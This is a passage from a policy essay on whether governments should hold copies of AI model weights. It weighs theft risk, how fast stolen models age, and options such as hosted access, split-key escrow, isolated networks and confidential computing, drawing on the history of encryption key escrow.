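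The developer's home country may lose some of its lead. Gekker and colleagues warn that a theft could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". That estimate seems too high for a model already on sale if published models are only months behind, but it could be right for a state with no strong developers of its own. Just Security says an adversary could also study the weights to develop competing systems, so some of the benefit could outlast the stolen model.

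People attacked with the stolen model have the least protection. A hospital that loses its patient records to a hacker was not a party to any agreement between the developer and the government. It may never learn that the hacker used a stolen model, let alone which copy it came from.

### What the thief could do

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large international group of experts, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. According to the report, stolen weights would probably pose risks similar to those of published weights, but the model would be more capable and might have no mitigations at all. Tests of models' hacking ability give some idea of the scale of these risks.

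One of AISI's tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 computers. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, matched Anthropic's closed model Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The simulated network has no staff defending it, so the test probably overstates what these models could do to a well-defended company. But AISI reports that two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began in 2023.

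The developers of the Firefox web browser publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. An attacker can study the fix, work out what was wrong and attack people who still have the old version. According to *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, GLM-5.3 developed such attacks for six Firefox releases in tests reported in October 2026. Each attack needed one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 to develop.

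GLM-5.3's weights are public too, so criminals can already use it for this without stealing anything. The damage from a theft is therefore only the extra harm criminals can do with the stolen model compared with the best model anyone can download. In an invented example, a criminal group could break into four companies a month with a published model and ten with the stolen one, so the theft adds six break-ins a month. If that difference stays the same until published models catch up, the theft adds 24 break-ins if they take four months and 48 if they take eight. Doubling the delay would then raise the expected damage as much as doubling the chance of theft.

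### The computers a thief needs

An amateur would find it hard to get the sixty-four accelerators that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3, and running many attacks at once would take more accelerators.

Once the thief has the machines, each attack may be fairly cheap. AISI's longest attempts at the simulated network cost about $85 each with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, at the prices Anthropic charged customers, so a thousand would cost about $85,000. A thief's costs would differ, because he wouldn't pay Anthropic's profit but might pay for rented machines that sit idle between attacks. An intelligence service could afford several times that amount. The need for hardware restricts who can use a stolen model and how widely, but it gives little protection against the foreign states most likely to steal one.

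The theft of a model's weights also matters less over time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best models' performance within a year or less. About a year after a theft, an amateur may therefore be able to run a different model of similar ability at home, even though the stolen one is still as large as before.

### How quickly a stolen model ages

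Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best published models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score for each model. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best published model available and found the last date when the leading model had not been clearly better. The lag was the time since that date.

The estimate depends heavily on what "clearly better" means. Test scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the results. Epoch counted a published model as having caught up if the model came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. When Epoch instead required the published model to have the higher score, the average lag grew to six months.

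Other estimates mostly fall between four and eight months:

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026, stricter test | General ability, average | 6 months |
| CAISI, May 2026, as National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
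| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's range for the lag was six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, and it has since narrowed. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, during which defenders can use the best closed models to repair their systems before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. If someone stole a model on the day of its release, defenders would have none of that time.

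Epoch's average probably understates the lag. Published models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder at the public ones. Developers also withhold some of their strongest models, which then have too few public results for Epoch to include. A government that took copies for review before release would hold such models. If a spy stole one of them 30 days before its release, a four-month lag would become a five-month advantage.

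An average can also hide a sudden jump. AISI cautions that its figures don't predict how soon published models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. When GLM-5.2 came out, CAISI judged that it was probably the best published model for hacking, but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

The lag also depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their weights. Beijing has proposed new export controls. Thorbecke's view in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* is that Beijing is making clear it can stop the flow of models, though it is not doing so now. If Beijing stopped the flow, a stolen American model would keep its value for longer.

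Closed models also improve quickly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes a February 2026 AISI estimate that the length of hacking task the best models could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, about 14 months after a theft, defenders with the newest model could handle tasks eight times as long as the stolen model could. But not every defender will have the newest model. When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Mythos 5 remained restricted to approved American institutions.

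### Permanent loss and falling value

Once a theft is discovered, an escrow agent can stop the thief from reading new messages, but a developer has no way to cancel stolen weights and so can't stop him from using the model. In that respect, the cryptographers' warning applies even more strongly to weights than to keys.

The escrow agent can't do anything about messages the thief has already recorded. When model weights are stolen, most of the harm is still to come, and defenders can prevent some of it. The developer still has the model and can use it to look for the same software flaws that the thief's copy would find. If a software company repairs a flaw and a hospital installs the update, the thief can no longer use that flaw against the hospital. Many organisations are slow to install updates, so this would reduce the damage without eliminating it. Updates would also do little about other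 dangers. If the model could help someone make a biological weapon, no software update would remove that ability from the stolen copy.

A theft of the developer's own copy couldn't be undone either. Irreversibility makes every theft more harmful, and it counts against a government copy to the extent that the copy makes theft more likely.

However, the theft of a model does less harm as the model ages, and this matters a lot for the copy of o3 at Los Alamos. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. In January 2026 Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.5, which scores 148.2 on Epoch's scale against 147.3 for o3, a difference well within the margin of error. A thief who stole o3 from Los Alamos today would get little he couldn't download, unless the laboratory had trained its copy on secret data.

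A government that wanted to keep up with the latest models would lose much of this protection. If it received each new model on release and replaced it after three months, a thief would always find one less than three months old. The thief would then have more than one month before published models caught up if they trailed the latest models by four months, and more than five months if they trailed by eight.

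Stolen weights don't expose everyone's messages, but a thief could still use them to harm many people. An attack on Firefox, for example, could affect anyone who had not updated it. He would first have to find a flaw and then carry out the attacks, and defenders could interrupt him. Someone with a stolen escrow key and recorded encrypted messages could read them without finding a flaw or carrying out an attack.

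A government could limit the harm from a theft by holding only models no more capable than those already published. For many purposes, though, it could then download a published model instead of keeping a secret copy.

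## Whether a government copy can be kept safe and limited

Most of a government's reasons for wanting a copy concern the latest models, and how much risk is added depends on how the government gets access to them. It can use a model on the developer's machines, send its own testers to the developer, store an encrypted copy in a vault, or run a copy itself, perhaps on special hardware that hides the weights from its own staff.

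### Leaving the weights with the developer

Hosted access creates no second copy of the weights, so it avoids adding another secret to protect and a concentrated target for attackers, two risks that Abelson and colleagues warned about in 2015. The developer can also easily enforce limits on access. If it agrees with the government on 30 days of testing by twelve named officials, it can open twelve accounts, log their use and close them on the last day.

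With only an account, officials can't run the most thorough tests or hide their questions from the developer, and they lose access if the developer fails. They could run the deeper tests through on-site inspection, in which government testers work in the developer's building on machines that hold the model, and leave with their results but not the weights. Guards can keep phones and portable drives out of the room.

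On-site inspection also avoids a second permanent copy, but it protects less against insiders because it puts more people near the weights, and the developer didn't hire them. The developer can reduce this risk by making the testers work through software that makes copying hard, as RAND recommends for a developer's own staff.

Testing a model with classified questions remains difficult. A nuclear physicist who types such questions into the developer's machine may leave traces there, and the developer couldn't keep any weights she had trained on classified examples. The government could bring its own computer into the building, load the weights, run the tests and wipe the machine before leaving. This would give the government a working copy for a week, and the two sides would probably argue about who could watch the machine being wiped.

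When several governments want to test a model, inspection works better than giving each of them a copy. If American and British testers use the same room in different months, both governments can test the model without creating an extra copy. Private auditors could work the same way. In September 2026 six technology companies signed the White House Accord, which Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes as voluntary commitments on controls and audits.

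### A key in five pieces

A sealed copy is only as safe as its key. A single key kept in one safe can be lost in a fire, but giving duplicates to several people creates more places to steal it from. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows how to divide a secret, such as a key, into pieces so that any group of pieces of a chosen size can rebuild it, while a group with even one piece fewer reveals nothing.

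The method relies on a fact about curves. Two points determine a straight line, and three points determine a parabola. To make three pieces necessary, someone draws a random parabola whose height at zero is the secret, and gives each holder the height at one other point. Suppose the secret is 7 and the parabola is 7 + 2x + x²:

```
Holder (x)     1    2    3    4    5
Piece         10   15   22   31   42
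```

Only one parabola passes through the first three points, and its height at zero is 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7. Any other three holders can find the same number with different multipliers.

A thief with only the first two pieces cannot determine the secret, because parabolas through both points can start at 5, 7, 9 or many other heights. With ordinary whole numbers, he could still work out that the secret is odd. Shamir avoided this by replacing every number with its remainder after division by a large prime, which makes every possible secret equally likely.

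Suppose each of five holders has an invented 5% chance of losing their piece to a thief in a given year, and the risks are independent. The thief needs at least three pieces:

```
Exactly three    10 × 0.05³ × 0.95²    0.113%
Exactly four      5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95     0.003%
All five          0.05⁵                0.00003%
Total                                  about 0.12%
```

The 10 is the number of ways to choose three holders from five. The total is about one-fortieth of the risk with a single holder. Requiring all five pieces would make theft less likely still, but one accident could make the key permanently unrecoverable. The table adds an invented 5% yearly chance that each holder accidentally destroys their piece.

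| Who has to act together | Chance that a thief gets the key | Chance that accidents destroy it |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 5% |
| Two of two, as with Clipper | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Three of five | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Five of five | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

These figures assume that the holders are independent. If there were also a 1% chance that a single order or software flaw would release all the pieces, the total risk of losing the key would be about 1.1%, nearly all from that one cause. Shamir thought his method ideal for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests". For a deposit of weights, the pieces might go to the developer, a court, a weapons laboratory, an office of Congress and a bank. A president could order the laboratory to give up its piece but would still need two others.

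The holders also have to renew their pieces, because a spy might steal one this year and another two years later. Over five years, each holder's 5% yearly risk grows to 22.6%, and the chance that the spy collects at least three pieces grows to about 8%. Shamir proposed drawing a new parabola with the same secret and replacing all the pieces, so that old ones don't combine with new ones. With yearly renewal, that chance is about 0.6% over five years.

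Splitting the key among separate holders deals with several of the 2015 objections. Nobody needs access to the copy within two hours, so the holders can keep their pieces offline and check a request properly. No single employee can unlock and leak the copy. But while the copy stays sealed, the government has only insurance against losing the model and can't test or use it.

### When someone opens the vault

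One of Shamir's examples was a company that signs its cheques electronically. Three executives insert their cards, and a machine rebuilds the signing key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. This works because the company needs the key for only a moment, but a model's weights have to stay readable for as long as anyone uses the model. Destroying the key after decrypting the weights would not help, since a thief could copy the decrypted weights without the key.

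New models also need new deposits. If five developers each deposited four versions a year, the holders would have twenty files to look after. They could give each deposit its own key, and each holder would then guard twenty key pieces. Or developers could encrypt all their deposits with one public key, and each holder would keep a piece of the matching private key. That would be simpler because a new deposit would need no new pieces, but anyone who collected three pieces could open all twenty models. Escrow agents faced much the same choice between one key for everyone and a key for each user.

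### A running copy on an isolated network

A working copy can give officials everything they want from custody. The usual protection is an isolated network, where staff carry software and new models in, and results out, on disks that guards have checked.

Malware can reach even an isolated network. Stuxnet, a program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, reached computers with no internet connection, apparently on USB drives. Abelson and colleagues note that it relied on signing keys issued to legitimate companies. But Stuxnet was built for sabotage and didn't need to send data out, whereas someone stealing weights would have to get terabytes out of the network.

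Isolating a government copy from the internet does little to answer the cryptographers' objection about insiders. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, took a large collection of documents from the agency's classified systems in 2013, and their isolation from the internet didn't stop him. The cryptographers' objection about ready access also remains, because the weights are readable while the model runs.

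A working copy is easier to protect if few people have a reason to access it, and American policy may make that difficult. Three days after the June 2026 order on AI security, President Trump signed a memorandum telling the national security agencies to make the best models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If ten agencies each installed a copy, and each copy had an independent 1% risk of theft per year (an invented figure), the chance that at least one would be stolen in a given year would be 9.6%. It would probably be safer for all ten to share one copy that they could only send questions to.

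### Hardware that keeps the weights encrypted

Hardware for what engineers call confidential computing keeps weights encrypted in a computer's memory and decrypts them only inside protected chips. Roughly, it works like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip.
2. At the government site, the chip signs a statement of exactly which software it is running.
3. Whoever holds the key to the weights checks the signature and the software, then sends that key in a form only the approved chip can read.
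4. The chip decrypts the weights inside itself and runs the model. Administrators see questions and answers but can't read the file.

This partly overcomes the main weakness of a sealed copy, because starting the model need not make the weights readable to staff. But somebody still has to hold the key. If the developer holds it, the developer can refuse to send it the next time the machine restarts, so the government still depends on the developer. If one government office holds it, a few officials could decrypt the file on an ordinary computer.

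Splitting the key among five holders would help here too. Any three could release it to an approved chip, so neither the developer nor any single agency would control the model. But this would make the system more complicated, and complexity was one of the main objections to exceptional access in 2015.

The hardware is also weakest against someone with physical access to it. In October 2025, American university researchers described an attack, TEE.fail, in which a device costing less than $1,000 sits between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to recover secret keys from protected parts of Intel and AMD processors. The administrators of a government site have the physical access such an attack needs. Anyone who stole the chipmaker's signing keys could also make an unsafe machine look approved.

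Confidential computing may be more useful on the developer's own servers, where it could hide the physicist's questions from the developer without moving the weights. A government that trusted the hardware would then have one less reason to ask for a copy.

| Arrangement | Deep tests | Questions hidden from the developer | Works without the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Partly | Only with special hardware | No |
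| Testers on site | Yes | Partly | No |
| Sealed copy with a split key | Not until opened | Not until opened | Yes, once opened |
| Working copy on an isolated network | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Working copy in encrypted memory | If the approved software allows them | Yes | Only if the developer can't withhold the key |

### How access to communications spread

Each of these designs depends on the government continuing to use it as promised, and the history of wiretapping and encryption gives some reason to doubt that the government would.

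The 1994 U.S. wiretapping law first applied to telephone companies. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended it to broadband and to Internet calling services that connect to ordinary phones, and in 2014 Comey asked Congress to extend it to messaging too. Clipper was mainly for telephone calls, but the key recovery plans that followed it also covered e-mail and stored files.

Access spread between countries partly by example. Abelson and colleagues predicted in 2015 that if Britain forced companies to provide access, other countries "would certainly follow suit". Britain passed its law the next year. In 2026 a Canadian ministry spokesman defended Bill C-22 partly by pointing out that every other G7 country already had a lawful access law.

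The other way was through shared equipment. The American company Cisco based its wiretapping design for Internet networks on European standards, and several European carriers installed insecure versions before an IBM researcher pointed out the problem in 2010. The features that intruders used in Greece arrived the same way. A copy of weights in a government vault does not spread this way because it isn't part of a product that other countries buy.

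Expansion wasn't inevitable either. Congress has not granted Comey's request, most governments declined to join America's key escrow policy in the 1990s, and the European Union has retreated from compulsory scanning of messages. Britain reportedly narrowed its order to Apple after American politicians objected. The record suggests that officials tend to ask for more and that organised opposition sometimes stops them.

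### Whether limits on weights would last

Government access to AI models has widened quickly. The June order set up the 30-day reviews and also directs officials to help state and local authorities use such models. The memorandum on national security use came three days later. By August about 100 organisations had early access, according to De Mooy, with no published rules for choosing them. Most of this access appears to be hosted, so it need not have created new copies.

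The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the promise to keep the programme voluntary lasted less than a month. Leicht observes that governments often partly reverse such controls on AI, "but something usually sticks".

Limits on what a government may use its copy for may be especially hard to maintain. Mondaq's *License To Model* describes contract terms, still proposals when it was published, that would let the American government use any AI tool it buys as it likes. A government that rejects a supplier's restrictions on a hosted service is unlikely to accept stricter ones on a copy of the weights that it holds itself.

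The arrangements also differ in who could enforce a limit. With hosted access, the developer can close an account when an official uses it for a purpose that isn't permitted. With a sealed copy, three of the five holders could refuse to open the vault, but after opening it they would have no technical control over how officials used the model. With an ordinary working copy, only the law, auditors and the agency's own managers could restrain officials, and a developer who suspected misuse might have no way to confirm it.

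### If one government gets a copy, why not another?

Most of the American government's reasons for wanting a copy apply equally to Britain and France. They also have isolated networks and questions they need to keep secret, and since the suspension of Fable 5 they have more reason than the United States to worry about losing access to a model. Need therefore doesn't justify giving a copy to only one government.

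Washington could offer two other grounds. It could say that only a developer's home government may hold a copy, a simple rule that would keep the number of copies low. Or it could set a security standard and allow copies at any site that met it. The standard sounds fairer, but each ally that met it would add another place from which the weights could be stolen. Refusing a country that met the standard would also be a diplomatic insult.

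A home-government rule is more realistic for weights than it was for messages. A messaging company with users in a hundred countries had to deal with a hundred governments, any of which could threaten to block its app. The Center for American Progress considers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind the clear leaders among AI developers, and all three answer mainly to American law, although DeepMind has its headquarters in London. If France asked OpenAI for its weights, the company could refuse and still sell accounts to French customers. It would have stronger grounds for refusing if the United States banned the export.

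The legal basis for such a ban is less settled than the Fable 5 episode may suggest. A Biden administration rule would have created an export category covering model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog. Sending the weights abroad looks more like an ordinary export than letting a foreigner ask a model questions, so officials could probably find a way to block it. But they might also decide to share the weights. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists among the unknowns whether the American review framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments.

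The home-government rule would also have to apply to the United States. If an American law demanded weights from every company that sold AI in the country, a French developer would have to hand over its weights. France could then demand the same of OpenAI, and copies would multiply much as police keys might have. A country that wants to refuse such demands from other governments therefore has to limit its own demands to domestic developers.

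### The 2015 questions and the American framework

Abelson and colleagues wanted answers about the scope, design, operation and ending of any access system. Most of their questions also apply to the unpublished American framework for reviewing AI models.

| Question, adapted from the 2015 list | Public answer for the US framework |
|---|---|
| **Scope:** which systems does it cover? | Partly: advanced closed models, according to leaks, but the threshold is classified |
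| **Scope:** can a company refuse? | Yes on paper, though critics doubt it in practice |
| **Scope:** how will it handle other countries? | No |
| **Design:** what will it cost? | No |
| **Design:** can outsiders review the technical details? | No |
| **Operation:** who supervises it? | Partly: the order names the agencies involved but no independent supervisor |
| **Operation:** who is liable if a secret gets out? | No |
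| **Ending:** who will measure its benefits and abuses? | No |
| **Ending:** when does it expire? | The order sets no date |

Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the big companies have read the government's review framework, while the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A coalition from both left and right wants the framework published. Keeping the tests themselves secret is easy to defend, because a developer could train a model to pass them, but it is harder to justify hiding whether officials receive a copy of the weights or an account for using the model.

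The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), relaying Axios' sources, reports that several administration officials will have clearance to use a model under review. The need for clearance at least suggests that someone has considered the risk from insiders. But the Congressional Research Service warned in July that collecting sensitive details of models in federal systems could attract attackers. It also found the funding unclear.

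On supervision, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" in October 2026, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and including the vice president and the Treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, which decides which models qualify for review. The group's members all serve the president, as both of Clipper's escrow agencies did.

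A developer whose weights leaked would get little help from the June order because, according to the text in the Federal Register, it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A developer could write stronger terms into its own agreement or sue under another law.

De Mooy proposes that the government publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed and for how long, give developers written reasons and a way to appeal, and let a model go ahead if the review ran out of time. Under this proposal, the programme would lapse or go back to Congress for renewal if officials repeatedly failed to report. But the government reportedly told CAISI soon after the order to stop publishing its assessments of models.

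An expiry date would work well for hosted access, because the accounts would close, but less well for a copy. The order limits access to 30 days but has no provision for deletion. Even if it required deletion, a laboratory that returned a drive or wiped a server could not prove that nobody had kept another copy.
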